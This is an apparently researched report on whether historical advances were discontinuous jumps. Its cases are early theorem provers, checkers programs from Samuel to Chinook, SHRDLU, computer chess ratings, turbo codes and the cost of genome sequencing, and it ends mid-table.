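That summer Wang also wrote a program for the predicate calculus, which adds the words "all" and "some". It proved about 85 percent of the book's more than 150 theorems of that kind. Wang reports in *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, a later collection of his essays, that he improved the program in the summer of 1959. It then proved all of them, and more than 350 theorems in total, in 8.4 minutes. He had spent seven hours coding the theorems for the machine, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*.

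The method becomes slow when a statement contains many logical words, because some of them split a line into two lines that must both be valid. Wang gives an example that uses "if and only if" 13 times. Its proof has about 16,000 lines, and he estimated that the machine would need five hours to work out and print it.

### Which of the two was the jump

Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 about 240 times as fast as the Logic Theorist, or nearly 3,000 times as fast counting only the time Wang's program spent calculating. Wang thought the comparison showed that the Logic Theorist's approach was fundamentally inadequate. He wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had taken a butcher's knife to a chicken and failed even to kill it. Some of the difference in speed may have come from the computers, but a faster computer alone could not have guaranteed that the Logic Theorist would reach an answer.

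Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks Wang had not quite understood what Newell, Shaw and Simon were trying to do. They wanted to imitate how a person looks for a proof, as part of a theory of human problem-solving, and an efficient proof generator would not have served that purpose. But they had invited Wang's criticism by giving the impression that the only alternative to heuristics was the hopeless British Museum algorithm.

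Logicians had known a much better alternative for decades. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the letters in a statement. Theorem 2.45 has two letters, so its table has four rows, and anyone can check by hand that the theorem holds in all of them. In 1921 the logician Emil Post had, in effect, shown how to turn such a table into a proof of the kind *Principia* uses. Wang's method drew on work by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen from around 1930. His speed was new, but reliable procedures for these theorems existed before computers did.

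Neither program's advance can be expressed as years of progress at an earlier rate, because neither had an established trend before it. The Logic Theorist had no predecessor at the same task. Davis's 1954 program could decide statements about the addition of whole numbers, a different problem, and he says its great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Wang's program had only one predecessor. If either program was a jump, Wang's has the stronger claim because of its speed and the number of theorems it proved. The Logic Theorist probably mattered more for its techniques, such as working backwards and creating subproblems, which many later programs used.

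Wang's success with the predicate calculus was also less impressive than it looked. His program proved all of the book's theorems in the predicate calculus, which seemed extraordinary because no procedure can decide every statement in it. But Wang discovered that these theorems all belonged to a small and easy class, whose statements can be written with every "all" before every "some". He was open about this, and thought the most interesting lesson was how little of the predicate calculus the theorems needed.

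He also tried to write a program that would select interesting theorems. It formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems, because his rules for recognising trivial ones were too crude. After a few hours there were so many that he did not try to analyse them. In 1965 he described seven harder problems for computers, four of them from number theory. In a lecture written in 1982, he said he knew of no one who had solved any of them by machine.

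Later researchers made progress by removing one obstacle after another. Early programs for the predicate calculus substituted terms into a statement blindly and could prove only the simplest theorems. In 1960 Dag Prawitz found a way to avoid creating terms before they were needed, but his method still produced huge expansions of the statement. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule that is enough for the whole predicate calculus and easy for a computer to apply. Davis says it revolutionised the subject. But a program using only that rule could easily produce thousands of intermediate statements without finding a proof, and researchers went back to looking for ways to guide the search.

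### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent much of the 1950s and 1960s on a program that played checkers (draughts). It appeared on television on 24 February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that showing it to shareholders would raise the company's share price by fifteen points, and it did.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead, trying each of its possible moves, each reply to those moves, and so on as far as time allowed. Suppose it can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A higher score is better for the program.

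| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −3 and B is worth 1. The program plays B, even though A could lead to the best position. With a deeper search, it works back from the last positions in the same way, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

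Since it could rarely search to the end of a game, it needed a way to judge unfinished positions. Samuel used a scoring function, which adds up several features of a position after multiplying each by a weight:

score = *w*₁ × lead in pieces + *w*₂ × lead in kings + *w*₃ × lead in available moves + …

The program improved in two ways. It stored positions it had met, with a record of how good they had proved to be, and used these records in later games. It also adjusted its weights by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. Whenever its score for a position differed from the value it found by looking further ahead, it changed its weights to bring the score closer to that value. If it played better than the fixed copy, the copy took over its weights. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel with coining the term "machine learning" for this work. Self-play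 later helped train AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional at Go in 2016.

### The game against Nealey

In 1961 the editors of a book on artificial intelligence asked Samuel for a paper that included his program's best game. He decided to challenge a strong player, and in 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players.

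The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account of Nealey's game against Samuel's checkers program by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later wrote a much stronger program. Nealey was not yet a state champion, though he won the title four years later, and he had not played in the main national events. The position was a draw until his 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. On its 25th move the program made a serious mistake that would have let him draw, but he missed the chance and lost. Afterwards he praised the machine for a perfect ending "without one misstep". Samuel also missed the mistake and annotated the move as a masterstroke.

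So neither player was as strong as the result suggested. In a rematch by post that lasted more than five months, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 IBM helped sponsor the world championship match on condition that the two finalists, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, each play four games against the program, which lost all eight.

Many people still thought that computers had mastered checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be a completely decidable game within ten years. Magazines in the late 1970s described computers as unbeatable at it. Because of this mistake, most researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for 25 years. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had turned down his application for research on checkers, the official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game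 thirty years ago?"

### How checkers was solved

Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had started work on their own program, Chinook, in 1989. Like Samuel's, it looked ahead and scored positions, but it could also play many endings perfectly because the team had computed them backwards. They began with positions where a player has already lost, then marked as wins all positions from which the opponent can move to one of these. They continued until they knew the result of every position with a given number of pieces. According to the university's *Project Milestones*, their first database covered all 7 million positions with up to four pieces. By 1994 they had covered 444 billion positions with up to eight.

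In 1992 Chinook narrowly lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, the best player of his time. They played again in 1994, but Tinsley withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook became champion. *How Checkers Was Solved* reports that Tinsley died seven months later, never having truly lost a match to Chinook. By 1996 Chinook was clearly stronger than any human player, and the team retired it.

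After Tinsley died, the only way Schaeffer could show that Chinook would have held its own against him was to solve the game. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one, but a proof can leave most of them out. To prove that a player can avoid losing, the team had to find only one good move for that player in each position they considered, though they had to account for every reply by the opponent. They searched forwards from the starting position until the lines of play reached endings they had already solved. On 29 April 2007, after 18 years of nearly continuous computing apart from a break between 1997 and 2001, they completed the proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

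Chinook's success came 45 years after the game against Nealey and 32 years after Bellman's deadline. Nobody regularly recorded how well programs played checkers in the meantime, so it is impossible to tell whether Chinook was ahead of a trend. Its success seems less sudden given the larger databases and years of computing behind it. It also followed a long period when few people were trying.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

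Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU worked out what "it" and "the one" referred to, moved anything in the way, and could afterwards answer questions about why it had done each thing.

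Earlier programs that conversed in English had mostly looked for keywords and filled in prepared replies. SHRDLU analysed a sentence's grammar, turned its meaning into a small program, and ran that program on a complete description of the scene. These parts worked together, so SHRDLU could use the scene to choose between readings of a sentence. For example, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a block that is in the box or to a pyramid that is on a block. SHRDLU could look for a blue pyramid on a block and reject the second reading if there wasn't one.

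Winograd's program combined grammar, meaning and planning unusually well, and it seemed like a great advance towards machines that understand language. But its method depended on a world small enough to describe completely. Winograd defined each word by what it meant for the blocks. "Big" needed only a rule about size, and "own" only a list of the user's objects. Outside that world, people use such words in ways that depend on a great deal of ordinary knowledge.

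Winograd himself gave the example of a city council that refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if the reason is that "they" advocated revolution, it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a program has to know something about councils and demonstrators to tell who is meant. Adding more blocks to SHRDLU's world would not have supplied this knowledge, and nobody found a practical way to write down enough of it by hand for SHRDLU's method to work on ordinary conversation.

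The published conversation was also a poor guide to how SHRDLU would handle other sentences, even ones about blocks. Winograd later recalled that he had worked through the conversation line by line, and that a question outside it might not get an answer. In a world of blocks, a skilful programmer can anticipate most of what a demonstration will need. A good performance therefore shows that the program can handle those cases, but is weak evidence of its general ability.

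### The forecasts of 1958

In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell made four forecasts for the next ten years. The Logic Theorist was part of their evidence.

| Forecast | Closest later event |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
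| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | David Cope's programs wrote pieces in the style of Bach and other composers in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Computer models became common, but most theories still do not take this form |

The forecasts about chess and mathematics were right about what computers could eventually do, but it took nearly forty years instead of the predicted ten. Even these dates depend on reading the forecasts generously, since Deep Blue never held the official title and mathematicians could reasonably disagree about how important the Robbins conjecture was. Critics also disagreed about Cope's music.

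Simon and Newell had seen computers go from proving no theorems in logic to proving 38 within about a year. But the first success at a task doesn't show how fast later ones will come, and nobody in 1958 had measured how much harder the next steps would be. The Logic Theorist's new proof of theorem 2.85 was a much smaller achievement than an important new theorem, and beating Nealey was much easier than beating Hellman.

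Many researchers considered chess especially important because they thought a machine that could play it well would be close to general intelligence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that chess had no practical importance, but he hoped work on it would help with more significant problems. Deep Blue eventually won with very fast search and specialised knowledge of the game, but it could not play checkers or hold a conversation.

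### The measured record in chess

Chess is the only one of these fields with a long, regular record of its best programs. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

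Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91.

Applied to checkers, the same formula shows how little the Nealey game proved. If draws are left out, a player as good as Nealey would beat him half the time, and a clearly weaker player, rated 200 points lower, would still win about a quarter of the time. The eight losses in 1966 are much stronger evidence. A player as good as the two finalists would lose eight games in a row only once in 256 attempts, and even less often in practice, because strong checkers players often draw.

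The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play thousands of games against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in these ratings between 1984 and 2018. When some programs moved to a faster computer in 2008, the average program on the list gained about 120 points, which roughly explains why ratings rose more there that year than on other lists. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) continues the series to 2022, but it relies largely on the same Swedish ratings, so it isn't an independent check.

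The Swedish list did not include Deep Blue, which ran on specially built hardware, so Deep Blue could have been ahead of the trend even though the list's record is smooth. It beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and that score of 58 percent corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2795, which would put Deep Blue at about 2850. With only six games, this estimate could be off by more than 100 points.

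The match got so much attention because a computer had passed the best human player, but programs can reach that level by improving gradually. A small gain in strength was enough to turn a narrow loss to the world champion into a narrow win. Stafford reports that the best programs now have ratings above 3600, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two scales are only roughly comparable, because people and programs rarely play rated games against each other. If they are treated as the same scale, Carlsen at his best would expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of these programs.

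## Turbo codes, 1993

Error-correcting codes protect digital messages against noise. Engineers have known since 1948 how good the best possible code can be. They spent 45 years slowly approaching that limit, and in 1993 three researchers in France announced a code that closed most of the remaining gap.

### How a code corrects errors

When a signal is weak, a receiver sometimes reads a 0 as a 1. The sender could transmit every bit three times and the receiver could take the majority value, but the message would take three times as long to send. In 1950 Richard Hamming of Bell Laboratories found a method that needs fewer extra bits. In the example Science News used to explain it in 2005, the sender adds three check bits to a four-bit message, choosing each so that a certain group of bits contains an even number of 1s.

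| Check bit | Group with an even number of 1s |
| --- | --- |
| Bit 5 | Bits 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Bit 6 | Bits 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
| Bit 7 | Bits 2, 3, 4 and 7 |

For the message 1010, the check bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the sender transmits 1010011. Suppose noise changes bit 3 and the receiver gets 1000011. The groups for check bits 5 and 7 now contain an odd number of 1s, while the group for check bit 6 is still even. Bit 3 is the only bit in both odd groups but not the even one, so the receiver changes it back. The method corrects any single error in the seven bits, but fails if there are two.

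The code rate is the share of transmitted bits that carry data, which is 4/7 here and 1/3 for sending everything three times. Check bits use up energy too, so engineers compare codes by the energy received for each bit of data, divided by the strength of the noise. They express this signal-to-noise ratio per bit in decibels (dB):

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(ratio)

An increase of 3 dB doubles the ratio, and 10 dB multiplies it by ten. Without any code, a receiver needs about 9.6 dB to get only one bit in 100,000 wrong.

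### Shannon's limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which anyone can send data reliably:

capacity in bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Below this rate, suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above it, no code can. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a history of the field, restate the limit as the least energy each bit of data needs. If a system sends *b* bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, then:

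signal-to-noise ratio per bit > (2ᵇ − 1) ÷ *b*

An ordinary code of rate 1/2 sends one bit per second per hertz, so the ratio of energy per bit to noise density must be above 1, or 0 dB. Codes with lower rates use more bandwidth and can need less energy per bit, but the ratio can never fall below −1.59 dB. Sending data without a code took about nine times as much power as a perfect code of rate 1/2 would need.

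Shannon proved that a long code chosen at random would almost certainly be good, but he did not show how to construct one that was practical to decode. To decode a message, a receiver would have to compare the signal it received with every possible message, and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible messages for 1,000 bits of data. The codes that coding theorists knew about at the time were not as good as random ones.

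### Slow progress, 1949 to 1992

For two decades most specialists used algebra to design codes whose transmitted blocks differed from one another in as many places as possible. Marcel Golay's 1949 code corrects any three errors in a block of 23 bits, but it saves only 2.3 dB. Decoders for such codes usually began by turning every received signal into a definite 0 or 1, so a faint 1 counted as much as a strong one. Costello and Forney estimated that discarding this information lost 2 to 3 dB.

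Convolutional codes, which Peter Elias invented in 1955, worked better in practice. The encoder stores the last few bits of data, and each bit it sends depends on those and the current one. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published an efficient method for finding the most likely message that could use the strength of each received signal.

Some specialists still thought the subject was finished. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave what people later called the "coding is dead" talk, in which he compared coding theorists to rats shut in a pen for too long. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, waved an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding.

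The most powerful codes usually went into spacecraft first, because their signals are so faint that a fraction of a decibel is worth a lot of money. *A History of Channel Coding in Aeronautical Mobile Telemetry and Deep-Space Telemetry* (2024) reports that even the Pioneer missions used codes that let engineers estimate the original bits without a decoder, apparently because they feared that coding would lose data.

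For Voyager in 1977, engineers combined a convolutional code with a Reed–Solomon code, which is good at correcting the bursts of errors that a Viterbi decoder leaves. The combination became NASA's standard. After the main antenna of the Jupiter probe Galileo failed to open, engineers reprogrammed the probe's computers around 1992 with a much more elaborate version. Its decoder used the bits it had already recovered reliably to try the rest again.

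The table shows how far each code was from the limit for its own rate, calculated from the figures that Costello and Forney give.

| Date | Code | Distance from the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949 | Golay's code | 7.2 dB |
| About 1968 | Convolutional code with Viterbi's method | Roughly 4 dB |
| 1977 | NASA's standard | 2.5 dB |
| About 1992 | Galileo's code | About 2 dB |
| 1993 | The first turbo code | 0.7 dB |

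These distances are for one wrong bit in 100,000, except Galileo's, which is for a stricter standard. The table omits the Pioneer code of 1968 because its published gain is for one wrong bit in 200. By that lenient standard, the code was already about 2 dB from the limit, so progress after 1968 may have been even slower than the table suggests.

### The 1993 paper

Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented their turbo code at a conference in Geneva in May 1993, in the paper *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*. The code had a rate of 1/2 and worked on blocks of 65,536 bits. After 18 decoding passes, fewer than one bit in 100,000 was wrong at a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of 0.7 dB, compared with Shannon's limit of 0 dB. The result came from a computer simulation of about eight million bits, which would contain around 80 mistakes at that error rate, enough for a reasonable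 but not very precise estimate.

Other accounts, including IEEE's *Turbo Codes*, put the distance at 0.5 dB because they measure from a slightly different limit. The code used only two signal levels, and with that restriction even a perfect code of rate 1/2 needs about 0.2 dB.

### How large the jump was

If the gap had been shrinking by a fixed number of decibels each year since 1949, it had gone from 7.2 dB to 2 dB in 43 years, or 0.121 dB a year. The turbo code removed another 1.3 dB about a year later:

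1.3 ÷ 0.121 − 1 ≈ 10 years

That is right at the minimum for a moderate jump. Decibels are logarithmic, so this straight line corresponds to an exponential trend in power. The line would have reached Shannon's limit in about 2009 and then crossed it, which is impossible. A curve on which the gap to the limit shrinks by a fixed percentage each year avoids this and gives larger jumps.

| Records that set the trend | Fixed number of decibels a year | Fixed percentage a year |
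| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949 and 1992 | 10 years | 34 years |
| 1977 and 1992 | 38 years | 70 years |
| 1949 and 1977, leaving out Galileo | −5 years | 18 years |

One could argue for starting the trend in 1977, because progress slowed sharply after that, but the trend would then rest on only two codes. One could also argue for leaving out Galileo's code, because it needed an exceptionally large decoder. Without that code, the turbo code comes five years later than the straight line predicts, because NASA's standard had stood for 16 years.

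The percentage curve has a drawback too, because tiny improvements count as enormous progress as the gap approaches zero. In 2001 researchers reduced the gap to 0.04 dB with another kind of code. That would be a jump of more than 30 years on this curve, even though it reduced the power needed by only about 10 percent. On the straight line since 1949, even a perfect code in 1993 would have been only 15 or 16 years early.

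Measured by distance from the Shannon limit, the turbo code was probably a moderate jump but not a robust one, and it isn't large under any of these choices.

There was hardly any jump on the simpler metric of energy per bit of data, where Galileo's code needed 0.8 dB and the turbo code 0.7. Galileo's code achieved this by sending more than six bits for every bit of data, which matters little in deep space but would waste scarce bandwidth on Earth. Its decoder also had to track 16,384 possible states of the convolutional code, while each of the turbo code's two encoders had 16. Later turbo codes with lower rates clearly beat codes like Galileo's, according to *Turbo Codes*, a page by an engineer who built a prototype decoder for NASA's Deep Space Network.

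The European Patent Office's *Claude Berrou* repeats the popular claim that turbo codes could halve the power a transmitter needs. This is fair for ordinary systems of the time, which were 3 dB or more from the limit according to *The Invention of Turbo Codes* (Berrou, 2023). Compared with NASA's standard, turbo codes saved 1.6 dB, or about 31 percent of the power. Neither saving is large enough to stand out in the long record of total telecommunications capacity.

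### How turbo codes work

A turbo code combines two simple codes that would be unremarkable on their own.

1. The sender transmits the data unchanged.
2. A small convolutional encoder reads the data in order and produces check bits.
3. An interleaver shuffles the data, and an identical encoder produces check bits from the shuffled version. In the 1993 design, the sender dropped half of all the check bits to keep the rate at 1/2.
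4. At the other end, a decoder uses the received data and the check bits from the original order to estimate the probability that each bit is a 1.
5. Another decoder does the same with the shuffled data and its check bits, taking the estimates from step 4 into account.
6. It passes its own estimates back, and the two decoders repeat the process until they agree. This typically takes four to ten passes.

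The decoders express each estimate as a logarithm:

*L* = ln(probability of 1 ÷ probability of 0)

A positive *L* means the bit is more likely a 1, a negative *L* means a 0 is more likely, and an *L* further from zero means more confidence. The *L* values of independent pieces of evidence add together. Suppose the received signal for a bit gives −0.5, which weakly suggests a 0. One decoder's check bits contribute +0.8 and the other's contribute +1.6. The total is +1.9, which means about an 87 percent chance that the bit is a 1.

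Each decoder passes on only the part of its estimate that is new to the other. Otherwise each would get its own evidence back and count it as independent confirmation. After many passes, both would assign very high probabilities to wrong bit values.

The interleaver helps for a similar reason. If noise ruins several neighbouring bits, one decoder may have too little information to recover them, but in the shuffled order those bits are far apart and surrounded by good ones. The shuffling also makes the code behave more like the random codes in Shannon's proof. Berrou compares the two decoders to people solving the same crossword, one with the row clues and the other with the column clues.

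### Why this is affordable

An exact decoder would have to find the most likely of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible messages, a number with almost 20,000 digits. For a single convolutional code, Viterbi's method avoids checking every message, because earlier bits affect later ones only through the encoder's small memory. Viterbi's method doesn't work for both codes at once, because the interleaver scatters neighbouring bits across the whole block and the decoder would have to track far too many combinations.

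A turbo decoder deals with one simple code at a time. At each bit, an encoder can be in any of 16 states and move to two others, which makes 32 possibilities. The decoder goes through the block forwards and backwards, so the total for the 1993 code is roughly:

65,536 bits × 32 possibilities × 2 directions × 2 decoders × 18 passes ≈ 151 million steps

Doubling the length of the block only doubles this work, while for an exhaustive search it would square the number of messages.

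The result is an approximation, and the decoders do not always find the most likely message. Once the error rate falls below about one in 100,000, more signal power helps much less, because some of the code's blocks differ from each other in too few places. Robert McEliece, a coding theorist at the California Institute of Technology, thought that specialists before 1993 had concentrated too much on finding the best answer when a good enough one required far less computation.

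### How specialists reacted

Claude Berrou was a professor of circuit design, and neither he nor Alain Glavieux was known to coding theorists. Guizzo (2004), in *Closing in on the Perfect Code*, reports that the two were surprised that digital receivers did not use feedback, which was routine in amplifiers. When they first simulated their scheme in 1991, Berrou asked himself every day whether the program had a mistake.

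Many experts in Geneva assumed that the paper's results were wrong. Costello and Forney recall comments such as "they must have made a 3 dB error", and some specialists didn't bother to read the paper. The auditorium was still full, mostly of younger researchers. Within about a year, other laboratories had reproduced the results.

Several parts of turbo codes were developed before 1993. Forney had combined simple codes into stronger ones in 1966, and four researchers had published the basis of the turbo decoder's algorithm in 1974. At the 1993 Geneva conference where turbo codes were presented, another group presented a similar rule for passing on only new information. Specialists who knew all this still found the performance hard to believe, which suggests that experts would not have predicted it.

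### Gallager's forgotten codes

Robert Gallager had found another way to approach the limit more than thirty years earlier, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His low-density parity-check codes use even-odd checks like Hamming's, but each check covers only a few bits in a block of thousands. In a typical rate-1/2 design, each check covers six bits and each bit belongs to three checks.

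The decoder starts with a probability for every bit. For each check, it estimates each of the six bits from the probabilities of the other five. It then combines the evidence about each bit from its different checks and repeats the process. In 1995 Niclas Wiberg showed that this method and turbo decoding are versions of the same algorithm.

Gallager's codes were too demanding for the computers of the early 1960s. He recalled that the largest machine at MIT then had about as much computing power as a mobile phone in 2005. The company Codex held the patents, and Forney, who worked there, later said he was embarrassed that the company had never seriously considered using the codes.

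In the mid-1990s David MacKay at Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently rediscovered codes of this kind. MacKay showed that they could perform close to Shannon's limit with blocks of 1,000 to 10,000 bits. Other researchers then improved the codes by including some bits in more checks than others. The decoder can determine these bits reliably early on and use them to work out the rest. The code that came within 0.04 dB of the limit in 2001 was of this type and used blocks of ten million bits.

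### Could it have happened earlier?

By the 1980s, Gallager had already published both the codes and the way to decode them. In 1981 Michael Tanner pointed out that such decoders would suit integrated circuits, but specialists largely forgot his paper too. Coding theorists in the 1980s lacked nothing comparable to the fact about uranium that was still unknown when Szilard looked for a nuclear chain reaction in the mid-1930s. Costello and Forney find it easy to explain why people ignored Gallager's codes in the 1960s and 1970s, but not why they kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s.

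Researchers later found even simpler codes. In 1998 one group described a code that repeats each bit several times, shuffles the copies and adds them up one at a time, sending only whether each running total is odd or even. It came within about 1.5 dB of the limit, closer than any code before 1993. An engineer in the 1950s could have built the encoder, though not a decoder fast enough to be useful.

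The jump probably came about ten years late rather than thirty, because cheap chips that could run these decoders were still a long way off in 1963. If specialists had kept working on Gallager's codes, performance might have improved gradually as computers did, with no jump in 1993. Science News reports that Gallager's simulations came very close to Shannon's limit, although it gives no figure. If that is right, the turbo code was a smaller advance over earlier work than it seemed, because people had forgotten Gallager's results.

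We can't tell from Gallager's case how often good ideas go unused. We know about his idea because others eventually rediscovered it, and many neglected ideas were presumably neglected for good reason.

### From the laboratory to the phone

Turbo codes came into practical use about ten years after the paper. By 2004 third-generation mobile phones in Japan used them for pictures, video and email. The phones still used convolutional codes for calls, because the repeated passes of turbo decoding caused too much delay for conversation. The European Space Agency's SMART-1 mission to the Moon, launched in September 2003, was the first space probe to send its data with turbo codes. Satellite links for aircraft and internet access also came to use turbo codes.

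France Télécom had sponsored Berrou and Glavieux's work and owned the turbo code patents, while Gallager's patents had expired. This gave companies another reason to use his codes, which became part of standards for satellite television and fast Ethernet. Fifth-generation mobile networks also use them for data.

Shannon's limit left little room for further power savings. At 0.04 dB from the limit, a transmitter uses less than 1 percent more power than the theoretical minimum. Blocks of ten million bits are impractical for a phone, and shorter blocks cannot get as close. Dolinar, Divsalar and Pollara therefore compared turbo codes with the best possible performance at each block length in *Code Performance as a Function of Block Size* (1998). Engineers could still make decoders faster and simpler. But in 2005 Thomas Richardson, who had helped design the improved versions of Gallager's codes,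 told Science News that turbo codes and their successors were probably "the last big leap in coding".

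## The Human Genome Project and the cost of sequencing

The Human Genome Project was an effort by thousands of researchers to read the DNA of a human being. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It progressed steadily towards its goal, unlike the Manhattan Project, though people often call it a breakthrough. The cost of sequencing DNA fell fastest a few years after the project ended, when the decline sped up but did not happen in a single jump.

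### Reading DNA in fragments

DNA stores information as a sequence of four chemical bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A human genome has about three billion bases. Machines in the 1990s could read at most about a thousand in a row, so researchers had to read millions of short fragments and work out how they fitted together.

The project used a method that Fred Sanger and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. A technician copies a DNA fragment many times in a solution that includes some altered bases. A copy stops growing when it picks up an altered base, so the solution ends up with copies of every length. An electric field sorts the copies by length, and a marker shows which base each one ends with. Reading these last bases in order, from the shortest copy to the longest, gives the sequence.

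A computer joins the fragments where they overlap. For example, it can combine GATTACAG, ACAGGCT and GGCTTTA into GATTACAGGCTTTA, because each fragment ends with the four bases that begin the next. The fragments come from random places, so some parts of the genome turn up many times and others not at all. Coverage is the number of bases read divided by the length of the genome, and it determines roughly how much is missing:

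share of the genome missed ≈ *e*^(−coverage)

Onefold coverage misses 37 percent of the genome. Sixfold coverage misses about 0.25 percent, or seven million bases, and takes 36 million reads of 500 bases each.

Repeats cause more trouble than gaps of this kind. Many sequences occur in several places in the genome, and if a repeat is longer than a read, the computer can't determine which neighbouring sequences belong to which copy.

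### The map and the shotgun

The public project dealt with repeats by mapping the genome first. Researchers broke the genome into large pieces, typically 100,000 to 200,000 bases long, grew copies of them in bacteria, and worked out their order. They then broke each piece into small fragments, read those, and reassembled the piece. A repeat could cause confusion only if it occurred twice within the same piece.

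Craig Venter, a former laboratory chief at the US National Institutes of Health, wanted to skip the map and break up the whole genome at once. He had already sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995. Dr. Dobb's reports that he founded Celera Genomics in 1998, after the Institutes rejected his proposal. Celera read both ends of DNA fragments whose approximate length it knew, so it could estimate how far apart two stretches were even if a repeated sequence lay between them.

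According to Weitzman's *The Celera paper*, Celera's 300 machines produced 175,000 reads a day, or about 580 each. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), the company's account, reports 27 million reads from five people's DNA in nine months. These gave only 5.11-fold coverage, which Celera raised to an effective eightfold by adding the public project's sequence, cut into 550-base segments.

Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, objected that Celera's human genome assembly was not a real test of the shotgun method. Celera had cut up the public sequence so regularly that the overlaps preserved its original order, and they calculated that twofold coverage with such segments was enough to rebuild almost all of it. All three were leaders of the rival project, but their criticism seems fair. The method did work on the fruit fly, where a later check found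 Celera's assembly highly accurate, though a fly's genome is only about a twentieth as long as a typical vertebrate's.

### From the draft to the last gap

In June 2000 President Clinton celebrated the draft sequence at the White House. *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reports that the draft covered 90 percent of the genome, with more than 150,000 gaps. The version announced in April 2003 covered 92 percent, with fewer than 400 gaps. Researchers did not fill the last gaps until March 2022. By then some machines could read 150,000 bases at a time, long enough to span many repeated sequences.

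The often-quoted figure of 99 percent for 2003 refers only to the part of the genome that contains genes. We can track how much of that part had met the "finished" standard of fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the figures for 2000 and 2003. For 2001, *Meeting Highlights* (Wixon, 2001) cites a progress report that 1.75 billion of 2.9 billion bases were finished.

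| Date | Finished share |
| --- | --- |
| June 2000 | 25% |
| October 2001 | 60% |
| April 2003 | 99% |

The share grew by a little over two percentage points a month in both intervals. Neither announcement marked a sudden change in the work.

Much of the growth in output came from higher spending. NHGRI's yearly budget for sequencing centres rose from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002. The machines also improved, as thin capillary tubes replaced slabs of gel. All the world's genome projects together sequenced about 200 million bases in 1998, according to Department of Energy figures cited in Physics Today. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives the project's target as 500 million finished bases a year at less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 the project was producing over 1,400 million a year at less than 9 cents each.

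Sequencing accounted for only a small part of the $2.7 billion. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, put the draft at about $300 million and finishing it at another $150 million. The rest paid for things such as mapping, new technology and the genomes of other organisms. Comparing $2.7 billion with today's price of a genome therefore exaggerates the fall in the cost of sequencing, by a factor of about nine if the draft is the right comparison.

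### Twenty years of costs

Since 2001 NHGRI has collected costs from the centres it funds. It calculates the cost of a genome from the cost of reading a million bases:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

The result covers labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing, and a share of the price of the machines. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* lists the excluded costs, which include developing new methods and most of the analysis. The result is an estimate for a hypothetical genome, since the centres spent most of the early years on other species. In October 2005 the estimate for a human-sized genome was $13.8 million, while the whole project to sequence the dog genome, which is similar in size, cost about $30 million.

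Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, print the series up to May 2022. It divides naturally into three periods.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Average fall per year | Time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
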